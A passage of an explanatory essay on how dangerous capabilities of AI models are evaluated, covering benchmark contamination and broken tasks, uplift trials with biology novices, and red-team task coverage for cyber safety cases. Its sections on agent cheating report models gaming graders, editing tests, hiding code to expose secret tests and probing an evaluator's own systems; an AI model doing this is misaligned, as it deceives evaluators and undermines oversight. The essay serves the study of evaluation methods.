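Models can exceed such a ceiling if they have memorized the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which wasn't in the description. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. A capable programmer who had never seen the project would have failed the tests. Passing from memory is another form of the coincidental success that Harding and Sharadin's definition is meant to exclude.

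To see how common such memorization was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro to be harder than its predecessor. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes 731 public tasks in four programming languages and announces that the center will use the benchmark to track the capabilities of leading models. The best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

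OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates, from two reviews, that about 30 per cent of the 731 tasks are broken. An automated filter first checked each task's instructions and tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. In the first review, AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 (27.4 per cent of all tasks) as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this second review classed 249 (34.1 per cent) as broken.

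Unlike the 59.4 per cent, this figure refers to the whole public set. It could be too low, because nobody checked the 445 unflagged tasks as closely. If the filter missed defects in a tenth of them, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 294, or 40 per cent of the public set. The figure could also be too high, because the engineers saw only suspect tasks and could consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion. It also may not hold for the tasks that Scale AI keeps private.

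A broken task can also be too easy. For 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, the engineers most often chose low test coverage as the main defect, meaning that the tests check too little and an incomplete solution can pass. The best score, 80.3 per cent, confirms that models pass many broken tasks. If 27.4 per cent of the tasks were broken and impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 72.6 per cent. A model that scores 80.3 per cent must therefore have passed at least 28 per cent of the broken tasks, or at least 42 per cent using the engineers' count. It may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or benefited from tests that were too lenient. Simply adding or subtracting 30 points therefore can't correct a score on SWE-bench Pro.

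OpenAI traces many of the defects to the tasks' origin in open-source projects. Developers there write tests to check one particular repair, often after a long discussion, and don't intend them to fairly assess someone who has read only the first message. The Decoder reported that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding agent index in mid-June, before OpenAI published its audit.

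### Checking a test before using it

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build tests for AI agents. The team of 25 includes Sayash Kapoor, who warned about the flight-booking test, and staff of the British institute.

A few trial runs would reveal some defects. A known good solution should pass, and an empty one should fail. Those two checks would have missed the test that looked for get_annotation, because the original repair contains a function of that name. A third check would probably have caught it by running the tests on a solution from a programmer who had seen the description but not the repair.

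METR's *Desiderata*, its advice to task designers, covers faults that make scores too low and faults that make them too high. It advises against scoring programs that fail an agent for a small formatting error, and against tasks that end in a yes-or-no question, because the answer is easy to guess. METR suggests hiding a random ten-character string for the agent to find instead.

### Automatic tests and human reviewers

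Even a sound automatic test may measure less than people assume. METR has twice compared such tests with human judgments of the same work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests in 38 per cent of runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready for use. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't work properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of these four, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers had spent on an average task.

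That study was small, and its reviewers didn't maintain the projects. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 solutions by five models and 47 human repairs that the projects had already adopted, and decided whether they would accept each one without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human repairs, so METR scaled the scores so that 68 per cent acceptance counted as 100. A model whose solutions they accepted 34 per cent of the time would score 50.

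After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some didn't fix the fault or broke something else, and others worked but were badly written. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems.

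METR checked whether particular failed solutions were good, while OpenAI's audit checked whether the tests would reject a good solution if someone wrote one. METR showed the maintainers 31 solutions that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 problems, and they found valid work on only one of those problems. OpenAI found that most of its 138 problems had tests that reject valid work or were otherwise unfair. Both results can be true, because a flawed test does not lower a model's score when its solution is wrong anyway. METR's sample is also small. With valid work on one problem in 27, the true share could be as high as 16 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

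Whether automatic or human scoring is better for a dangerous-capability evaluation depends on the harm. An attacker doesn't care whether an attack program is well documented, so a test that checks only whether the program works may be close to the right success condition. If the concern is that an AI system could run a long research project by itself, badly written code matters more, because the system would have to build on it for weeks.

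### Cheating in agent evaluations

An agent with a terminal and an internet connection can look for loopholes that no reviewer thought of. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched for cheating in the records of past tests at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as it was then called. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators implemented it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. One form is *solution contamination*, in which the agent obtains information that gives the answer away. Another is *grader gaming*, in which the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task.

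The definition applies whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule. CAISI's *Background* argues that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intention, though a model's willingness to disobey instructions is a serious problem in itself.

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that CAISI had too many records to read by hand, so it had language models search them using a list of known tricks. People then checked each reported success. The table gives the share of all runs in which an agent passed by cheating. The true shares may be higher because the search may have missed some cases.

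| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that suited only the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Disabled the target without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Most of these rates are too low to affect an average much, but the cases weren't spread evenly across models or tasks. CAISI found five runs in which a model passed SWE-bench Verified by gaming the tests. All five were o4-mini's, and they made up 1 per cent of its runs. On CVE-Bench, several models independently found the same loopholes in particular tasks. CAISI's version had only 15 tasks, so a few flawed tasks could distort the result.

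Whether a shortcut should count depends on whether the attacker in the threat model could also use it. In CVE-Bench, agents were asked to disable a server by exploiting a specific flaw, and some disabled it by a cruder method. They did not show the skill the test was meant to measure, but a real server's owner would be no better off than if GPT-5.5 had broken in through an unintended flaw like those in ExploitGym. Copying an answer from a published walkthrough is different because a real target doesn't have one.

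Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. Every model that CAISI checked tried at least once to guess a secret string on Cybench without solving the task, and none guessed correctly. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the scoring program restores the tests before running them.

Britain's AISI found that every model it examined in hacking tests tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. One model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

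Evaluators can detect cheating directly by setting tasks that can't be done honestly. CAISI describes work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who made impossible versions of well-known benchmarks, so passing required cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. AISI found no such trend in its hacking tests, which could be solved honestly. A model that can do a task doesn't need to cheat to pass it, so the two findings may be compatible.

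### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, one model's *time horizon* changed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how cheating was treated. METR researchers introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it is predicted to complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The model usually finishes such tasks much faster than a person would, and a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can work alone for two hours.

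To calculate it, METR times people on a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then runs the model six times on each task. It fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve can be written as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which the formula gives one half. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The prediction is an average over tasks that may differ greatly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

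The horizon becomes very sensitive to scoring when a model does well on the longest tasks in the set. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model succeeds on 70 per cent of four-hour tasks and 45 per cent of 16-hour tasks. The curve through these two points gives a horizon of about 12 hours. If rescoring some runs raises the second figure to 60 per cent, the horizon rises to 57 hours. At 65 per cent it is about 690 hours, far longer than any task the model has attempted.

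METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in a trial submission to reveal the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
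|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Its current tasks can't give reliable values above 16 hours, which rules out the second and third estimates and most of the interval around the first. Discarding the runs also left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

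Each treatment also rests on a doubtful assumption about what the model would have done without the loophole. Counting cheats as successes assumes that it would have solved all of those tasks honestly, and counting them as failures assumes that it would have solved none. Discarding them assumes that the missing runs are like the rest, and leaving out refusals relies on the same assumption.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which prevents a model from earning credit for work it hasn't done. But this method risks understating a model's ability when evaluators want to claim that it can't do something. Like a refusal, a shortcut doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, so 11.3 hours may be too low. The specification may have caused some of the cheating, since METR believes that scaffold prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often models cheat. Evaluators could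 learn more by closing the loopholes and running the same tasks again.

METR's tasks also need occasional repair. METR (2026) removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others when it enlarged the set to 228. Defects matter most when evaluators measure high levels of reliability. One of the method's developers, writing for METR (2026), points out that if 2 per cent of tasks were broken, no model could score above 98 per cent, and every model's 99 per cent time horizon would be zero.

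METR had no usable horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it judged the model by scores that OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks and by the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. That may well be right, but other benchmarks can have the same defects, and nobody can tell from a trend whether a particular model has departed from it. METR also acknowledges that OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR didn't change its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information.

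## Trials with people who use a model

Most of the tests described so far run a model without human help. But a person who misuses a model brings knowledge, judgement and the ability to do physical work, so the two together may achieve more than the model does alone, or less. Harding and Sharadin therefore distinguish what a model is able to do from what a user is able to do with it. In their example, even if a model can't create malicious software, inexperienced programmers might be able to create it with the model's help, perhaps by reporting each error back until the program runs.

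Conversely, a novice may fail at a laboratory procedure even though the model she uses can explain how to do it. She may not know what to ask, may be unable to tell the model's good advice from its bad, or may spoil the sample. If the model gives her five methods and only one would work, she still has to find out which one.

Misuse causes harm only if somebody gets far enough with the task, so the risk depends on what people can do with the model. Sometimes this follows from what the model can do by itself. If a model can carry out a whole cyberattack from a one-line instruction, anyone who can type the instruction can attack with it. But in biology, somebody usually still has to do the laboratory work. The most direct way to find out how much a model helps is to give it to some people and compare their results with those of people who don't have it.

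### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe their trial as the largest and longest of this kind in a physical laboratory. The participants were mostly undergraduates. Half were in biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

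Participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The specification was deliberately sparse. Participants received a goal for each task but no method, and their only training was in laboratory safety and a four-hour course on using language models. They had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could make as many attempts as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

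Hong and colleagues had chosen the main outcome in advance: completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four participants with models did so (5.2 per cent), and five without (6.6 per cent). The table also gives the results for each task. The ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without. (Some of the percentages follow from the published ratios and differences.)

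| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing the virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring a genetic sample | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

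Taken alone, the top row suggests that the models did not help, but the rows below it suggest that they helped with four of the five tasks. None of these differences is statistically significant, and the top row is especially sensitive to the results of one or two participants. If one more participant with models had finished and one fewer without, its ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79.

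The gain in growing cells does reach statistical significance among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7 per cent with models, 62.5 without). This is one favourable result among several comparisons, so it deserves some caution. Participants with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average.

### Results for single steps

Hong and colleagues also recorded how far each participant got in four of the tasks, tracking 22 steps in total. A larger share of the group with models than of the group without reached each step except the last step of assembling DNA. These 21 results are weaker evidence than they would be if the steps were independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. In a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between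 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

Which group did better at assembling DNA depended on the success condition. The milestone for this task required one product with few errors, and 28.6 per cent of participants with models reached it, compared with 23.7 per cent of those without. Full success required two correct products, and the group without models did slightly better on that measure. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

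Milestones can also measure something other than progress. Among participants who used models, 14 succeeded at producing the virus, but only ten reached the milestone meant to mark partial success. One reason may be that, after the trial, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original. They made this change before they knew who had used models, because participants had received only small quantities of material.

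Because the results were sparse, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that on a typical task of this kind, people with AI would succeed 1.42 times as often as people without it. The 95 per cent credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95 per cent probability if the model's assumptions hold, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. (The interval for the core tasks in the table has the same upper end by coincidence.) The probability of any benefit was 85.5 per cent.

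For the core sequence, the same statistical model estimated a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate can exceed the observed ratio because it also uses data from the individual tasks, where there were more successes. That seems reasonable, but Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than one they had committed to beforehand. If gains of 1.42 at three tasks were independent, they would multiply to about 2.9. The estimate for the sequence is much lower, probably because the same skilled people tend to succeed at all the tasks and because the AI models didn't raise success at assembling DNA.

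Even the core sequence didn't test the whole process from beginning to end. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or buy anything, and the organisers supplied the DNA for producing the virus, so nobody depended on what they had assembled earlier. This may hide failures that occur between tasks, as may the prepared starting points that Phuong and colleagues gave their agents.

### What low completion rates do to a trial

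Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of people would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4 per cent with them. Two groups of about 75 would detect a difference that large 90 per cent of the time. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12 and 27 per cent, but the actual completion rates were far lower than any of these figures.

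A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. With a success rate of 6.6 per cent in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, to a rate of about 12 per cent. It would therefore probably have missed the effect if AI had nearly doubled the number of novices who finished. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, to a rate of about 17 per cent. By the usual formula, detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent with 90 per cent power would take about 350 people in each group.

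The confidence interval is more useful here than the finding of "no significant difference". Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, advise researchers to decide beforehand how large an effect would worry them, and then to test whether the true effect is smaller. Their example is a fivefold uplift. By that standard the laboratory trial is reassuring, because even the top of its interval is a 2.62-fold uplift. But a doubling may be worrying enough, and the trial can't rule one out. If a thousand people attempted the core tasks, a doubling would mean about 66 more successes.

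### How the participants used the models

The models helped most clearly with growing cells, which depends heavily on manual technique and a trained eye. Participants readily got step-by-step instructions for it. Assembling DNA required analysis that people do on a computer, but the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The group with models submitted its first requests for materials sooner but was no quicker to request the right ones. These details don't fit very well with the natural explanation for the weak results, that models can supply knowledge but not manual skill.

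The participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. However, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not have changed much. Hong and colleagues think the trial may underestimate what better-trained novices could do, and they warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

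### Novices working on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, found a much larger effect. Novices in this study worked on biology questions and programming tasks that they could complete entirely on a computer. The two studies used nearly the same generation of models but differed in most other ways.

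| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 57 novices: 47 with technical backgrounds who could program, 10 from other fields |
| Assignment | Random | Random for the 47; the 10 alternated between having models and not |
| Time | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks |
| Work | Physical laboratory tasks | Written questions and programming |
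| Main measure | Completing three core tasks | Accuracy |
| Without models | 6.6% | About 5% |
| With models | 5.2% | Over 17% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the participants with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but this number is an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from 5 to 17 per cent, a ratio of about 3.4, which is the figure to compare with the 1.42 from the laboratory. If accuracy without models was exactly 5 per cent, the confidence interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) corresponds to an accuracy ratio of roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which just overlaps the laboratory interval. The models probably helped more with the computer work, but some of the gap could be chance, and the difference in participants and time could account for more of it.

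Access to models raised scores on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology design problem, on which participants scored 0.58 without models and 0.53 with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because both groups received the published paper that described the method, so nobody had to search for it. If so, including a single document in the task specification removed most of the benefit of using a model. But the organisers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem, and some models refused to help, so the explanation is uncertain.

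The study also tested the models alone, and they often did better than the people using them. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.49 and novices with models scored 0.25. Novices could in principle match a model by copying its answer, but they had to choose which model to ask and which answer to believe. Participants with models were right only about 45 per cent of the time even when they reported complete confidence.

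Novices with models clearly beat the best model working alone on only one test, Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very difficult academic questions (0.28 against 0.21). A few participants found those questions posted online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on this test early. Even so, the result is weaker evidence that people and models do better together than it would be if the questions had been secret.

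A score for the model alone would therefore have overestimated what most of these novices could do with it. That score might be a fair estimate for a more experienced user who knows when to defer to the model.

### The case for measuring uplift directly

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that AI safety research should measure *harmful capability uplift*, which is how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm beyond what ordinary tools such as a search engine allow. Benchmarks usually test a model without a user. When researchers do involve people, they mostly ask them to judge the model's answers rather than use them. Other tests end once a model has produced something harmful, and don't measure whether anyone could act on it or could have found it elsewhere.

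They recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model, and dividing the average performance of people with the model (*HAI*) by that of people alone (*H*):

*U* = *HAI* / *H*.

If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, *U* is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has given people a new ability. In a small trial, this could easily happen by chance. If 2 per cent of people can do a task unaided, a control group of 25 has a 60 per cent chance of containing none of them, and a single success in the other group would then make *U* infinite.

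They also consider the ratio comparable across studies because it has no units. This is doubtful, since twice as many marks for a written plan is not the same as twice the chance of carrying it out. Of the nine earlier comparisons in their table, most concern planning or answering questions, four don't give the number of participants, and four don't give a ratio. The listed ratios range from 0.94, for teams planning a biological attack, to 2.5, for people who used Claude Opus 4 to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons.

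Such trials are expensive. Hong and colleagues needed a laboratory for eight weeks and paid participants for about 22,000 hours in all, yet the trial was still too small to detect a doubling. Using progress through the steps as a main outcome would yield more information from each participant, but the result would be harder to interpret, because a novice who gets further and then fails has not yet done any harm.

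Trials are also slow. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026. Participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last few days, so the results mostly concern models that were already being replaced. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that large trials can take months, and that repeating them too often could bring evaluation to a standstill. They propose predicting the uplift of a new model from its benchmark scores *B*₁ to *B*ₙ:

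*U* ≈ β₁*B*₁ + β₂*B*₂ + … + βₙ*B*ₙ.

Researchers would estimate the weights β from trials of older models. They would then run new trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is above some limit.

This would be much cheaper, but estimating the weights requires comparable trials of many models, and hardly any exist. Hong and colleagues chose models with high scores on biology benchmarks and found little effect in the laboratory, so benchmark scores may be only weakly related to how much a model helps with physical work. This relation may also change as people get better at using models.

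An outdated trial can still be useful as a warning if novices gained a lot from the old model, because they will probably gain at least as much from a better one. A finding of little or no uplift becomes outdated much sooner, because a newer model might give the right sequence where the old one gave a wrong one.

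## Coverage of red-team task lists

The tests so far use only tasks that somebody thought of. A model that fails to take over a simulated network, or that gives novices little help with five laboratory tasks, might still enable the same harm by an untested route. Task lists usually come from red teams, groups that attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A list's coverage is the share of the relevant routes to a harm that its tasks represent.

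### How routes drop off a list

Evaluators normally work from a harm to a threat model, then to the steps an attacker would take, and finally to proxy tasks for those steps. They can miss routes to the harm at every stage. Suppose a library worries that borrowers will use an AI model to escape their fines. Its evaluators picture a teenager with no technical training who owes $40. They assume she would have to find the staff login page, get a password, log in and delete the fine. They build a copy of the login page and test whether a model can get past it. When the model fails, they conclude from this one test that borrowers can't use it to escape their fines.

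The teenager could instead ask the model to write a convincing fake email in which the head librarian tells the front desk to cancel the fine. The evaluators missed this route because all the steps they wrote down went through the login page. They had already missed another when they chose a threat model that excluded employees, who could change the return dates in the loan records. Even if they had thought of the fake email, they might have left it out because testing it would mean deceiving their colleagues, whereas a program can check whether a password works.

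Losses compound across stages. If, hypothetically, each of four stages kept 80 per cent of the routes that reached it, the finished list would cover only about 41 per cent of the original routes (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Counting routes also treats them as equally important. If most real fraud happened by email, a list that covered nine routes out of ten but left out email would miss most of the fraud.

Evaluators of hacking ability like capture-the-flag challenges because a program can grade them. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes why AISI moved from adapting public challenges to building its own simulated networks, called cyber ranges. The public challenges were less complex than real attacks and rarely included the monitoring that real defenders use, so most of them could not test whether a model can avoid detection.

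### Testing the cyber inability argument

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out how a developer could argue from a list of tasks that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They call this an inability argument because it claims that the model couldn't do the harmful thing even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, from the same year, sketches a similar argument, explicitly without claiming that it would be sound. Goemans and colleagues, who don't promise safety either, want to spell out reasoning that developers already rely on so that other people can see where it might fail.

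The argument begins with risk models, which each combine an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. In the main example, a person with some technical knowledge but no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then picks proxy tasks, here two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Finally, the developer runs the tests and shows that the model doesn't raise the non-expert to the level of the next type of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". At each stage, the developer also has to support a claim that nothing important is missing.

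The first gap is novel attacks. Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, which by definition covers every possible attack. But nobody can list the novel ones in advance, so the developer has to watch for them after release, revise the safety case if any appear, and be ready to take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues admit that harm could spread faster than anyone could respond, that monitoring may miss what people do with an open model, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Monitoring after release also comes too late for anything a model does during testing, and in 2026 models attacked real targets during evaluations.

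For conventional attacks, the developer tests at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated abilities. Goemans and colleagues reason that if a model can't enable these, it is unlikely to enable anything worse. This assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for models. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on challenges that experts had graded by difficulty. The model failed four of the eight easy challenges but solved one of the 12 hard ones, which are difficult even for experienced practitioners. Its success rate fell from 50 per cent on the easy challenges to 14 per cent on the middle group and 8 per cent on the hard ones. The inference is therefore a fair guess on average, but a model that fails the easiest risk models might still enable a particular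 harder attack.

The total risk may also be unacceptable even if each risk model is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues say that the developer has to argue separately for the major kinds of risk that the total is acceptable. In a hypothetical example, if a developer accepts 20 independent risks, each with a 2 per cent chance of leading to a serious attack, the chance of at least one such attack is about 33 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰).

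Proxy tasks can stand in for a risk model only if failure at the tasks predicts failure at the real attack. Someone who can't find a flaw in a power company's software may still get in by tricking an employee into handing over a password. Goemans and colleagues treat targeted email fraud as a separate risk model, so the task list covers this route only if the developer includes that risk model. They also warn that a developer in a hurry to release an AI model may be tempted to pick tasks the model does badly on, and that separate scores may not show what a model can do by combining skills.

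The pass mark doesn't account for scale. Goemans and colleagues measure help by whether an attacker reaches a higher skill level. A model that let a non-expert launch the same crude attack on a thousand companies a day would do a great deal of damage without moving her to a higher level. Goemans and colleagues list this as a question for further research, but the omission seems serious because Rodriguez and colleagues concluded in 2025 that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them work at a larger scale.

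The last inference, that a model lacks an ability because it failed the tests, requires good elicitation. Goemans and colleagues assume that elicitation falls short only when evaluators put in too little effort or the model deliberately underperforms. They suggest, with some reservations, using further training to provide evidence against deliberate underperformance. Taylor and colleagues later justified those reservations when they found that training a model on one task could leave its hidden ability at another almost unchanged.

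Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but suggest that developers could give each a probability instead. If an argument depended on six independent claims and the developer was 90 per cent sure of each, it could be only 53 per cent sure that all six were true. If one claim was false, the model might still be harmless, but the argument would no longer show that.

A developer can't settle these questions for good at release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) compares AI safety cases with those in older industries, beginning with British nuclear power in 1965. Nuclear engineers treat a safety case as a document that lasts from the start of development until the plant closes.

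### Lists from past attacks and lists from an attacker's tasks

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to make coverage systematic by starting from what attackers do. They analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, involving actors from more than 20 countries, along with other records of attacks. From these they chose seven types of attack, based on how common and severe each was and how much AI might help with it: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, two common attacks on websites, and attacks through previously unknown flaws.

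They also used a standard division of an attack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to achieving the final goal. They then used incident records and expert estimates to look for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or knowledge from attackers. To test these bottlenecks, they took 50 challenges from the private library of the company Pattern Labs. Because the library is private, the answers are unlikely to be in models' training data.

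Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50, and its success varied a good deal between skills.

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and staying hidden | 40% |
| Writing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11.1% |
| Exploiting flaws | 6.25% |

An evaluator who tested only whether the model could exploit flaws, a skill that gets much of the attention in this field, would have thought it nearly useless to an attacker. Results from the wider list of tasks suggested that the model might help an attacker already inside a network stay there. Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluations often neglect such skills.

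These rates come from a small number of challenges. They are consistent with 6 successes out of 15, 3 out of 10, 1 out of 9 and 1 out of 16, which add up to the reported 11 out of 50. The challenges may also differ in difficulty. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the challenges about avoiding detection were easier for the model because they required fewer long sequences of exactly correct commands.

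A list built from past attacks leaves out those that nobody has tried or noticed. The preference for common attacks also makes the list less likely to include new ones. Supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with software that the victim will later install, are not a separate type among the seven. Some malware spreads this way, so this may only be a matter of classification, but the omission is unfortunate given what models did in 2026.

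Biological attacks are much rarer, so evaluators can't collect thousands of examples. In the Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework (2025), Ackerman and colleagues instead start from the tasks an attacker would have to carry out and attach questions for the model to those tasks. They call this a task-query architecture. According to *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), which proposes its own method for testing AI systems that do biological research, the framework covers how an attack would work in practice as well as what a model knows.

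A list written by experts can include a task that no past attacker has completed, which a list of incidents can't. But experts tend to think of the tasks that they would face themselves. The length of a list also doesn't show how much it covers. Rodriguez and colleagues' 50 challenges sample the bottlenecks in seven types of attack, whereas a biological list may contain many questions about a single task, which would measure a model's ability at that task precisely but not its ability at the others.

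*BioVeil MATRIX* criticises the Biothreat framework for concentrating on separate tasks, with no explicit scale for how serious misuse has become and no tracking of misuse from beginning to end. A model might give a fairly harmless answer to each question and still lead somebody from one stage of misuse to the next. *BioVeil MATRIX* reports that no existing framework combines such a scale with a threat model covering the whole course of misuse and a breakdown of how AI agents work.

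*ABC-Bench* (2026), a biological benchmark for AI agents, lists design principles that address some of the same gaps. It recommends testing models as agents with tools, because people now rarely use a model just to generate text. It also recommends an exactly described human baseline, so that evaluators can tell how much a model adds. Under its principles, threat models should draw on both past bioterrorism attempts and what new technology will make possible, and tasks should correspond to the steps of a pathway to harm. Evaluators can then estimate a model's chance of completing the whole pathway. That estimate carries the usual risks of combining results from separate steps, and it gives no information about other pathways.

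These criticisms concern published frameworks, and developers may run private tests that fill some of the gaps. But when a developer uses the results to argue that its model is safe, outsiders can't just assume that private tests have filled those gaps.

### Tasks described by outcome

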